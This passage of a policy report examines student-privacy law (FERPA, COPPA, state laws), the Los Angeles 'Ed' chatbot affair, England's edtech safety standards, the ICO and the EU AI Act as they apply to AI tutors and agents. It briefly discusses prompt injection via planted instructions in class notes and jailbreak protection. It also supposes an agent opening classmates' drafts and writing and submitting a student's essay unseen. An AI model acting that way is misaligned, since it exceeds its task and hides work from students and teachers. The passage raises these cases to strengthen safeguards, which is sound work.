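*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants suggested restricting AI's role at first and widening it as students gain skill. An agent could combine this with fading, in which support shrinks as students improve, by helping less with the skills the school is teaching and taking over routine tasks the student has already mastered. For example, it could help less each month with structuring essays while a student is learning to do so, and start copying deadlines into a calendar once the student can reliably plan a week's work. This design is sensible, but none of these trials tested it.

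Fading also requires data. To decide when a student needs less help, an agent needs some record of their mistakes, how often they asked for hints and how well they did without hints. Woollaston and colleagues recognise that this continuous monitoring raises privacy concerns. A record of which algebra skills a student has mastered this term would probably be enough for a maths tutor, and the school could delete it at the end of the year. The agent wouldn't need the student's email, full chat history or marks in other subjects.

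## US student privacy law and the Los Angeles "Ed" assistant

An AI tutor that gives less help as a student improves has to keep a record of the student's mistakes. Under US federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) restricts how schools share such records, and COPPA restricts what companies collect online from children under 13. Both laws usually protect a 12-year-old on a school account, but neither protects a 14-year-old on a personal account.

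### FERPA and the "school official"

FERPA applies to schools that receive money from US Department of Education programmes, which includes nearly all public schools but few private ones below college level. It protects education records, which the federal regulations (eCFR) define as records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. The format doesn't matter, so a grade in the learning management system counts as much as a paper file. Notes that a teacher keeps as a private memory aid don't count if nobody else sees them.

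Parents hold the rights under FERPA until the student turns 18 or goes to college. They can inspect the records, ask the school to correct them and complain to the Department of Education. The school also normally needs a parent's consent before it discloses anything that identifies the student, and a 14-year-old can't give that consent by pressing "yes" on a permission screen. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the consent to be signed and dated, and to specify the records, the purpose of the disclosure and who will receive them.

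Schools mostly don't have to collect a signed form from every family for every piece of software, and few could. They may share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them. A rule published in the Federal Register (2008) extended this exception to outside contractors, and AI suppliers now rely on it.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* gives four conditions for a supplier:

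- It does a job that the school would otherwise use its own employees for.
- The school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records.
- It uses the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.
- It fits the criteria for a school official in the notice of rights that the school sends to families each year.

A history tutor easily meets the first condition, since helping with essays is a teacher's job. A general-purpose agent that also compares shoe prices is a harder case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* quotes the official reasoning that contractors qualify because they are "acting for" the school, "not selling products and services", but most AI suppliers do both.

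Direct control is also difficult, because a district can't watch what happens on an AI company's servers. In practice, it exercises control through the contract and the product's settings. FERPA doesn't require a written contract for this exception, but a district without one would struggle to show that it had direct control.

Schools must also use reasonable methods to ensure that school officials see only the records they have a legitimate interest in. An agent helping with one essay has no obvious need for attendance records or the whole gradebook. Giving an agent narrow permissions is therefore fairly close to a legal duty, as well as a sensible defence against prompt injection.

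A supplier generally can't pass student records to another company without a parent's consent. The main exception, in eCFR's *What limitations apply to the redisclosure of information?*, allows a disclosure made on the school's behalf if it would be lawful without consent. The school must keep a record of that disclosure.

Enforcement is FERPA's weak point. The Department can ultimately withdraw a school's federal funding, but that penalty is so severe that the Department seems unlikely to use it over one piece of software. It can also bar a supplier from receiving records for at least five years. Parents can't sue to enforce the law, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). In *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the school superintendents' association, expects stricter enforcement after a Justice Department opinion that dealt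 partly with parents' access to records.

### COPPA and its amended rule

COPPA places its duties on companies. Its implementing regulation, eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, applies to commercial services directed to children under 13 and to any other commercial service with actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child. Personal information includes names, email addresses, photographs, voice recordings and identifiers that track a user across websites. It also includes any other information about the child that the company collects from the child and combines with one of these, so an essay draft stored under a student's name would count.

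Most nonprofits are exempt from COPPA. Khanmigo comes from a nonprofit, so the law may not apply to it directly, though a commercial tutor with the same features would have to comply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has amended its COPPA rule. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them (FTC, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). The current school year is therefore the first to start with the whole rule in force.

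A company must notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects a child's data. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment, a phone call to trained staff and a check of the parent's identity document. The company needs new consent for any material change in what it collects, uses or discloses. Adding a browser agent to a chatbot would probably count as a material change, because the company would start receiving whatever the child's browser has open.

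The amended rule also requires companies to let parents consent to the collection and use of their child's data without consenting to its disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is "integral" to the service. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC says that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI isn't integral, so a company needs separate parental consent to share data for that purpose.

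Companies may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must publish a written policy that states why they collect the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. The data an agent stores about a 12-year-old therefore needs a time limit. It is doubtful that "until the user deletes it" would qualify, because a child may never delete it.

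The company must have a written security programme with a named person in charge, safeguards that fit the sensitivity of the data, regular testing and at least one review a year. Before letting another company handle the data on its behalf, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other company can protect them, and must get written assurances. The rule doesn't mention prompt injection, but an agent's supplier could hardly claim to have assessed its risks properly without testing for it.

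### Can a school consent for the parents?

Since 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accepted that a school can act as the parents' agent. If a company tells the school what it collects and the school agrees, the company can presume that the parents have agreed too. According to the FTC's guidance for schools, this presumption applies only to data collected for an educational purpose and "for no other commercial purpose".

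That arrangement rests only on guidance. In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding it to the COPPA rule, along with definitions of a school and a "school-authorized education purpose". It left these provisions out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning to amend the FERPA regulations and the two sets of changes might have conflicted. Until the FTC decides whether to add them, it will keep enforcing COPPA according to the existing guidance, so districts can still consent for parents when a company uses the data only for education, K-12 Dive reported.

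The Public Interest Privacy Center (PIPC), in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, calls the FTC's reason "a flimsy excuse" and argues that leaving the exception out of the rule exposes children to greater privacy risks. That is a bit harsh on the FTC, since two agencies with conflicting definitions of school consent would also have confused schools. But the delay is a practical problem for AI products, because the 2024 proposal would have let a company use children's data to improve the particular service that the school had authorised. Without it, a district can't be sure whether its consent covers a supplier that uses students' chats to improve its tutor, or whether the parents have to agree. It is also unclear whether a school can give the new separate consent to third-party disclosure.

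In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and of leaving consent to schools without properly explaining what the schools were agreeing to. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay.

The FTC plans to reopen the COPPA rule to address age verification, according to *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026).

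### What state laws add

By March 2015, the FTC was warning schools in its guidance that state laws might also protect student data. It gave California's new Student Online Personal Information Protection Act as an example, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Continues to Update COPPA FAQs* (2015). Many other states have since passed similar laws.

California's law, as passed in 2014, applies directly to companies whose services are designed and marketed for schools and used mainly for school purposes. These companies may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for non-school purposes. They must keep the data reasonably secure and delete it if the school asks. The law covers students throughout primary and secondary school, so it protects a 14-year-old against the company itself, which neither federal law does. A separate California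 law requires districts' contracts with suppliers to state, among other things, that the district keeps control of student records.

The main gap in the 2014 law is that it excludes general-audience services, even those students can sign in to with a school login. It covers a tutor built for schools but probably not a browser agent sold to everybody. The law also lets a company use student information to develop and improve its own product. Its drafters were presumably thinking of fixing bugs, and it is debatable whether the same words allow a company to train a language model.

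Other states now have to answer that question. New Mexico's education department has proposed a student-data rule that would permit some AI training and leave existing contracts alone, according to Willis (2026), *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*. This exemption would weaken the rule considerably, because a district that signed a long contract last year could be stuck with the old terms until it ends. The teachers' unions' contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic go further by banning training on student data, and Randi Weingarten hopes such safeguards will one day be "embedded in law", according to Modan.

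### Following the data in the history assignment

Suppose a district gives its students an agent that can sign in to the learning management system, read the history assignment, open the shared class notes and search the web. Different laws apply if a student installs a similar agent under a personal account.

| | School account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Student aged 12 | FERPA, COPPA and state student-privacy law | COPPA, but only if the service is directed to children or the company knows the student's age |
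| Student aged 14 | FERPA and state student-privacy law | Neither federal law |

A 14-year-old student with a personal account is still covered by the company's own terms, and the FTC can act if the company breaks its promises. Some states also have general privacy laws, but none of these protections gives the school a say in how the company handles the student's data. California's law, for example, requires a company to get permission before it sells the data of anyone it knows to be under 16.

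The next table tracks each kind of data through the task. The middle column applies to school accounts at both ages. The last column applies to the 12-year-old on either account, if COPPA covers the service.

| Data | FERPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Page contents | Protects grades, feedback and other school records | Protects what the child types; less clear for pages the agent fetches |
| Screenshots | Protected like the page, if someone keeps them | Protects names and faces in them, with the same doubt about fetched pages |
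| Logins | Protects those the school keeps | Protects an email address used as a login |
| Memory | Probably an education record | Protected, and the company can't keep it indefinitely |
| Activity log | Unsettled | Protected if it is linked to the child |
| Company that supplies the model | Can receive records only for the school's purpose | May need the parent's separate consent |
| Websites visited | Sending them records needs consent or an exception | Sending them the child's details is usually a disclosure |

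**Page contents and screenshots.** When the agent opens the assignment on a school account, the school is giving its supplier access to education records, and all the conditions for a school official apply. On a personal account, the school has lawfully shown the grades to the student, and the student has passed them to the AI company. FERPA restricts the school, so it doesn't stop students from sharing their own grades, and the company takes on no FERPA duties by receiving them.

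If a school knows that outside agents are logging in and doesn't try to stop them, the parents of a classmate whose draft is in the shared notes might argue that the school has permitted access to their child's records. The definition of disclosure includes permitting access. The argument seems weak if the school can't tell an agent from a student, but it would be stronger if the school had a working block and left it off.

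COPPA raises a different problem with fetched pages, because it covers information collected "from a child". A name that a 12-year-old types into the chat clearly qualifies, but if the agent copies the name from the school's gradebook, the company could argue that it came from the school. The rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means", including passive tracking, which suggests that an agent working in the child's browser is covered. But the FTC said in 2025 that a company that learns a user's age from a reliable third-party platform isn't collecting personal information from the child. That comment was about age checks, so it doesn't settle the question for agents, though a company's lawyers would cite it.

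FERPA lets a school treat a user name as "directory information", which it can disclose more freely, but only if the name is useless without a password or something similar. A password can't be directory information, so a school that stores students' passwords with an agent's supplier is sharing information that FERPA protects more strictly. FERPA doesn't cover a student who types the same password into a personal agent, even though the password gives access to the same records.

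An agent with memory might save a note that the student has trouble structuring paragraphs. The note relates directly to the student, and on a school account the supplier keeps it for the school, so it probably meets both parts of FERPA's definition of an education record. The parents could then ask to see the note and ask the school to correct it if it was wrong. FERPA would not give them these rights if the student used a personal account.

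An agent's activity log might show that it opened the history assignment at 7.14 p.m., read two classmates' drafts and failed to open a locked reading. The law is unsettled on whether such a log is an education record. The log relates to a particular student, the supplier holds it on the school's behalf, and FERPA counts information "recorded in any way". But FERPA also requires that the record be "maintained", which courts have read narrowly. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court suggested that this means keeping records in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. In 2009 a federal court in California applied this reading to emails about a student and held that only those the school had placed in the student's file were education records.

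By that reasoning, a log that the supplier deletes after 30 days might not count as an education record, but a page of it that the principal puts in a disciplinary file almost certainly would. The family of a student accused of trying to open the locked reading could then see the page the school had selected, but might have no right to see the rest, which might show that the agent had acted on its own. A district can treat the logs as education records in its contract, without waiting for a court to settle the question, and set a retention period long enough for a family to ask for them.

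Many school products send students' prompts to a model run by another company. Under FERPA, the district's supplier can do this on the school's behalf, but the second company can use the prompts only for the same purpose. Under COPPA, the second company isn't a third party if it uses the prompts only to support the service's internal operations, so no separate consent is needed. The rule's list of such operations includes maintaining the service and personalising its content, but it doesn't mention generating an answer to an essay question. That answer is presumably integral to an AI tutor, in which case separate consent still wouldn't be needed. Neither argument removes the need for separate consent if the second company also trains its own model on the prompts.

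A web search for the causes of the First World War reveals very little about the student, but the agent could disclose far more by registering for a history archive with the student's name and school email address. On a school account, the agent could send the archive details from the school's records only with a parent's consent or under an exception. If the student was 12, the agent's supplier would also be disclosing personal information under COPPA. The archive would probably have no duty under COPPA unless it was directed to children, because it would receive only a completed form and wouldn't know that the student was a child.

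The same knowledge problem arises with the 12-year-old's personal account. A student who enters a false birth date to meet a minimum age of 13 may lose COPPA's protection, because a general-audience company then has no actual knowledge that the user is a child. The law therefore protects 12-year-olds who give their real age better than those who lie, although those who lie are more likely to be using an adult product.

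Parents who think a company has broken COPPA can complain to the FTC or their state's attorney general, but they can't sue under the law themselves, so they have to look for other grounds. On 1 December 2026, lawyers for a group of parents and students filed a class action in a federal court in Texas, asking the court to make Google disable many of the AI features in its school products. One of the lawyers, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, called it "fundamentally" a civil rights case (Sanganeria, 2026, *Parents sue Google over ‘coerced’ AI product integration in schools*).

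### The rise and fall of "Ed"

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, which has more than 500,000 students, launched an AI assistant called Ed. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented it as a personal assistant for every student. Ed was supposed to tell students and parents about grades, attendance and test results, point out missing work and recommend lessons, all in about 100 languages. It was at the second of the four levels of autonomy because it read students' records and discussed them but didn't hand in work.

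Ed needed a lot of data to do this. According to the education news site The 74, the contract connected Ed to the district's central student database and to a system that tracks special-education services. These records are among the most sensitive a school has.

The district hired AllHere, a small company known for a chatbot for reducing absences. Reports differ on the cost. *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* (Ding and Watson, 2026) puts it at $3 million, while Education Week (2026) describes a $6 million initiative. The $6 million is probably the contract's maximum over five years, and the $3 million is probably about what the district had paid.

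In June 2024, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because it was running out of money. The district took the chatbot offline three months after the launch, and it was never fully deployed, according to an earlier report in Education Week (2026). AllHere went into bankruptcy later in 2024.

#### What the former employee alleged

Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere, told The 74 in July 2024 that Ed had mishandled student data. He said the software put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question, shared those prompts with other companies that didn't need them, and processed seven out of eight requests on servers outside the United States. He said this broke the district's own privacy rules and exposed students to an unnecessary risk of a breach.

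He had worked on the software, so his account deserves to be taken seriously, but it remains an allegation. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry, and no published finding appears to have confirmed or rejected what he said. He warned that the data was at risk and did not report that anyone had stolen it.

#### The prosecution and the FBI inquiry

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder and former chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She was arrested at her home (Keierleber, 2024, *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*). The charges are securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The identity theft charge seems to concern a financial consultant whose emails she allegedly faked, rather than students, judging by the title of Fittes (2024), *AllHere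 Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*. The case is in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (Law360, *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*). The charges are allegations, and press reports in June 2026 still described her as indicted, with no mention of a conviction.

In the second inquiry, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters on 25 February 2026. Two days later the school board voted unanimously to put him on leave. He denied any wrongdoing and asked for his job back, according to PBS NewsHour's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). He resigned on 21 June, according to Blume's *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (2026).

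Nothing made public connects the investigation to the way Ed handled student data. Education Week reported in March that the searches stemmed from an investigation into AllHere, that prosecutors had not charged Carvalho, and that the affidavit behind the warrant was still secret. By June, the authorities had still given no details, and 10News' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* said only that the inquiry "appears to relate" to the AllHere contract.

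The district has since blocked generative AI on students' laptops and tablets, according to Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

#### Which safeguards applied

Ed ran on school accounts, so its users had about as much legal protection as American students get. FERPA covered the records Ed drew on, and the district could share them with AllHere without parental consent only if AllHere met the conditions for a school official. California's student-privacy law applied directly to AllHere because the company had built the product for schools. COPPA applied to the district's younger students, but the FTC had not yet added the requirements for separate consent to third-party disclosure and a written retention policy.

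If Whiteley was right, his first claim would be the most serious under FERPA. A school must use reasonable methods to limit a supplier to the records in which the supplier has a legitimate educational interest, and it's hard to see what interest anyone had in attaching a student's personal details to a question that didn't need them. Sharing the prompts with other companies may have been lawful, depending on what those companies did for AllHere and what they were allowed to keep. FERPA has no general rule against processing data abroad, so doing that wasn't by itself a breach, but the district's own policy was stricter.

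There is no public evidence that any of these laws helped anyone detect or stop a problem. The complaint came from an employee who knew the code. Parents could have asked to see their child's records, but the records wouldn't have shown which servers a prompt had passed through. The chatbot went offline because its supplier had run out of money, and the only criminal charges are financial. That doesn't prove that the laws failed, since the allegations may be wrong and the threat of penalties may have made AllHere more careful. But the safeguards depended on the district being able to check what its supplier was doing, and there is little sign that it could.

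A district could check how an assistant uses student data much better at modest cost. Before launch, the district's technical staff could use a test account with invented records, ask the assistant when the school library closes, and inspect everything the software sends out to answer. If the prompt contained the invented student's grades and disability plan, they would know within an afternoon that the software was sending too much. For an agent, they could repeat the test with a task that visits several websites and inspect what each site received.

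The collapse raised a problem that privacy law hardly addresses. A bankrupt supplier must still respect the limits on student records, but the people who knew where the data were may have left, and a district has little "direct control" over the records if nobody at the supplier responds. A district can prepare by keeping the records on its own systems, giving the supplier access through a key that the district can cancel, and requiring regular deletion during the contract instead of only at the end.

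## England's product safety standards and the EU AI Act

The American laws restrict what schools and companies do with a student's data, but they don't stop an AI tutor from writing the student's essay. England's standards cover both the data and the product's behaviour, but they are not law. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its rules for education don't apply until December 2027.

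### What the English standards require

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for AI products in England's schools and colleges. The department first published them in 2025. On 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

The first of the older sections, on filtering, requires products for students to block harmful content reliably throughout a conversation. Gemini would have failed this requirement in the self-harm conversation that Common Sense Media reported. The filter must also work on a student's own phone if the student signs in with a school account.

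The product must record prompts and responses, and alert staff if a student looks for harmful content or discloses something worrying. Before anyone can use it, the school has to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

On security, the department expects protection against "jailbreaking", in which users write prompts that get a model to break its rules, and against unauthorised changes to the product. Administrators must be able to give different users different permissions. Suppliers should test each new version with a realistic range of users before release, and involve children in testing products meant for them.

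The privacy section calls for notices that children can understand and a written assessment of the risks to their data. A supplier may use personal data to train a model only if it has confirmed a lawful basis for doing so. Even a supplier that meets the privacy standard needs a parent's permission to train on an under-18's essay, because students own the copyright in their essays.

The new section on cognitive development has the most detailed rules on how products should behave. Products shouldn't give "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default". They should start with hints, ask the student to try a first step, and "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". A student who wants to switch from coaching to a mode that gives answers more freely should meet some friction or need a teacher's approval. Microsoft's Study and Learn would probably not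 meet this standard in a school that also allows ordinary Copilot Chat, because students can switch freely between the two. The trials of AI tutors support the general aim, though not every forced delay helps.

The department also doesn't want products to seem human. Products should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or characters that suggest a person, except in short role plays with a teaching purpose. The American maths site with a cartoon version of each student's teacher would probably break this rule. Products need time limits that only staff can lift. They must look for signs of distress and direct the student to human help. They mustn't use flattery, guilt or false confidence to influence anyone.

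Bridget Phillipson, who announced the changes as education secretary, argued in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* that a machine that mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it too much. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, traces many of the new sections to discussions with students and suspects that many tools already in schools don't yet comply.

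### Who must meet them, and what happens if they don't

The standards are mainly for companies that develop educational technology or supply it to schools. Meeting some of them depends on companies further up the supply chain, but the school's direct supplier is still responsible. A small firm that builds a history tutor on another company's model is therefore responsible for that model's behaviour.

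However, the standards carry no penalty. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, describes them as non-statutory. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government was ensuring that schools and parents agreed before AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace reached primary pupils. Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, replied that the department "continues to encourage" companies to comply with the standards. She also referred schools to existing data protection guidance, but her answer included no new requirement for consent.

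Campaigners had wanted more, but the government rejected schools bill amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. The government said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools.

It began that consultation on 10 November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutors, school databases and filtering tools. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The scheme is still a proposal, but some of the rules on behaviour may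 become enforceable if it becomes compulsory.

The government can already enforce the standards through its own contracts. It is paying for AI tutoring tools that should reach schools from 2027, and expects to have up to eight suppliers. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* makes meeting the standards a condition for these suppliers.

Schools have firmer duties than their suppliers. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, the statutory safeguarding guidance in force since 1 September requires schools to review their filtering and monitoring every year. A school could use that review to ask a supplier how well its product meets the standards, which would give the supplier a commercial reason to comply, though not a legal one.

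### Three standards applied to an agent

The standards mention agents only in the phrase "conversational agents", which refers to tutors and chatbots that answer questions. They have no rules about using tools, acting on other websites or handing in work. Suppose a school in England gives its students an agent that can do all three, and a 14-year-old types "sort out my history assignment due Friday".

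The rule against full solutions fits this case fairly well. The department treats a request such as "complete this for me" as a sign that the student is handing over the thinking, so the agent should first ask what the student believes caused the war. But the rule concerns what a product provides or shows to the student, and an agent that writes and submits the essay might never show the student anything. That would clearly still be giving a full solution, yet a supplier that tested only the agent's chat replies could miss it. The department also lists pasting text into an answer box as a warning sign, but assumes the student does the pasting.

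The logging rule fits agents less well. Prompts and responses are the whole record for a chatbot, but if the agent's log recorded only these, it might contain the student's one-sentence request and the reply "Your essay is in", without the two classmates' drafts that the agent opened on the way. The department calls for "robust activity logging" that "includes" prompts and responses, so a supplier could reasonably record every tool call too. A school should ask for that in the contract. It should also ask how the product detects distress, because one of the signs is a spike in use at night, and an agent that checks deadlines at 2 a.m. could trigger an alert about a student who is asleep.

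The security rules rightly aim for products to operate safely under "adversarial attacks", which would cover an instruction planted in the shared class notes. But the specific expectations are about users who want prohibited material and people who tamper with the product. In a prompt injection like this, the student is innocent and the product is unchanged. Permission levels for different users don't help much either, because the agent uses the student's login. The standards lack a rule giving the agent its own, lower permission level.

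The department could fix most of this with a few sentences. It is working with Oxford University to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, and AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined scenarios. An agent that hands in a student's essay would be a good scenario to submit.

### The data regulator on children and on agents

Data protection law applies to suppliers whether or not they follow the standards. The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) also covers personal accounts, so a 14-year-old in England who installs an agent at home keeps more legal protection than an American student who does the same.

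The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, audited 28 suppliers of school technology in 2024 and 2025 and published *Edtech examined* in June 2026. Nearly three quarters couldn't prove that their additional uses of children's data were fair, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. Many used the data to develop products, some used it to train AI, and one sold anonymised profiles for education research.

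*The ICO's EdTech audit*, a summary by the law firm Freeths, attributes much of this to confusion about legal roles. A supplier that handles data on a school's instructions is a "processor". If it decides to use the data for its own purposes, it becomes a "controller" and needs its own lawful basis. Almost 70% of the suppliers had become controllers without recognising it. A company could easily make the same mistake if it improved its agent by studying students' failed requests.

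Some suppliers had added AI functions without safeguards, and some had released new features switched on by default. Both practices would be more dangerous if the new feature were a browser agent.

The audits led to 596 recommendations, and the companies accepted 98% of them. But the ICO didn't name the companies, and Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me told Schools Week that schools can't tell which products were breaking the law. This makes the findings much less useful to a school choosing a product. The British Educational Suppliers Association pointed to the good practice that the ICO also found in what it called a relatively small number of providers. However, the audits were voluntary, so the companies that took part may well have been more careful than average.

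A statutory code on children's data in education is due to follow. Children often have little choice about the technology their school uses, which is a good reason for a code. The ICO's report makes this point, and Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on Edtech* repeats it.

The ICO set out its early views on agents in a January 2026 report, which it says isn't guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*). It holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The risks it identifies include organisations defining an agent's purpose too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than a task needs. It also criticises systems "connected to databases not needed for their tasks".

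"Sort out my history assignment" is an open-ended task of this kind, and it wouldn't justify an agent opening the whole gradebook. The ICO's summary of the report doesn't discuss children separately, so a school has to combine it with the ICO's children's code, which covers the design of online services that children are likely to use.

The ICO has since made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". In October the ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

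### When a tutoring agent is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act doesn't apply in England, but a company that also sells its AI tutor in France has to follow it there. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few uses and places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act treats four educational uses of AI as high-risk. Three are deciding who gets into a school or course, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The fourth, which matters most for tutors, is evaluating what students have learned, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

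Applied to an agent that a school uses, the rules probably work out as follows.

| What the agent is for | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Listing deadlines and planning three evenings of work | Not high-risk |
| Writing the history essay and handing it in | Not high-risk |
| Marking the essay | High-risk |
| Scoring quizzes and using the results to choose what the student studies next | High-risk |
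| Watching for cheating during a test | High-risk |
| Judging from a student's face whether they are bored | Banned |

The second and fourth rows look reversed to anyone worried about learning. A careful tutor that gives less help as the student improves is high-risk because it evaluates the student, while an agent that writes the whole essay is not, because it evaluates nothing. The law's drafters were concerned with decisions that could shape a person's education, and the essay-writing agent makes no decision about the student.

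A company can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and tracking a student's strengths and weaknesses all term almost certainly counts as profiling.

The classification also depends on the purpose the company states for its product. A general-purpose agent may fall outside the high-risk rules because its maker doesn't offer it for marking. A school that sets it up to mark essays may take on the provider's legal duties, which few schools could meet. A tutor that a student chooses and uses alone at home is probably outside the rules too, since they refer to learning in educational institutions.

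The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would suit an agent better than the English standards do. The company must assess risks, including those to under-18s, and protect the system against inputs designed to manipulate it. The system must automatically log events, which should include submissions as well as chat replies. People must also be able to supervise the system and stop it.

The high-risk rules that provide these protections were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been delayed. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending law took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses on this list, including the educational ones. A school that buys an AI tutor in September 2027 will therefore have used it for about a term before the rules apply.

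The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so it doesn't cover analysing the meaning of what someone writes. An AI tutor may therefore respond when a student types that they can't cope, as the English standards require, but one that detects sadness in the student's voice would need the safety exception. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images apply from 2 December 2026.

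### Whether to monitor students' chats

The English standards give priority to safeguarding. A student may tell a study tool about self-harm before telling any adult, and a safeguarding lead can't help without knowing about it. Phillipson justified the new rules partly by citing high-profile cases that raised fears that unregulated chatbots were linked to self-harm.

The argument for privacy is that students practise more honestly when nobody is watching, which is why Microsoft hides their chats from teachers by default. A student who expects the teacher to read everything may not want to ask what an alliance is in the third week of lessons on the First World War. Monitoring could also make students less safe if it pushes them to personal accounts, where they can say the same things and the school gets no alert. Neither side has strong evidence. None of the tutor trials compared students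 who knew staff could read their chats with students who knew nobody could.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a safeguarding lead and a history teacher need different information. The department's rules partly reflect this difference by sending serious alerts to the safeguarding lead. Teachers can learn how much personal or emotional information a student shares, but "without directly disclosing the content of these inputs". Suppliers should keep only the data needed for monitoring and not use it for anything else. Under the ICO's children's code, students should also be told clearly when someone is monitoring them.

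Products must report to teachers how often students engage in "cognitive offloading", the department's term for getting the product to do the thinking. These reports are a bigger threat to honest practice, because a student who asks for a worked example after three failed attempts could look much like one who asked straight away, and might stop asking. The department doesn't clearly require figures on individual students, so a supplier could try giving teachers class totals, which would still show that half the class is getting stuck on the same reading.

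Monitoring an agent's actions is easier to justify than monitoring a student's practice. Handing in an essay, emailing a teacher or opening a classmate's draft affects other people, and a record of those actions needn't reveal mistakes the student made while studying. The record would still need its own tight access rules, because it could show whose drafts the agent had opened and whom the student had emailed.

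## School bans, moratoria and rules by age

England's standards describe how AI products for students should behave, but in 2026 several American school districts removed students' access to generative AI, at least on school devices. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, reports that the country's two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, did so for the 2026–27 school year after campaigns by parents, teachers and other residents.

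### New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September, New York City announced that schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade (aged about 13). *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) estimates that this affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total. The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade.

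High schools may use generative AI only in limited ways. Up to 50,000 students, or about one in six above eighth grade, can join one of five pilots, with a trained teacher supervising and no more than five classes per school. Most of the tools are for short exercises. Students use Quill, which supports close reading and writing, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths coach, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. Some career courses may use other AI tools under supervision. Every high-school student also takes two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks.

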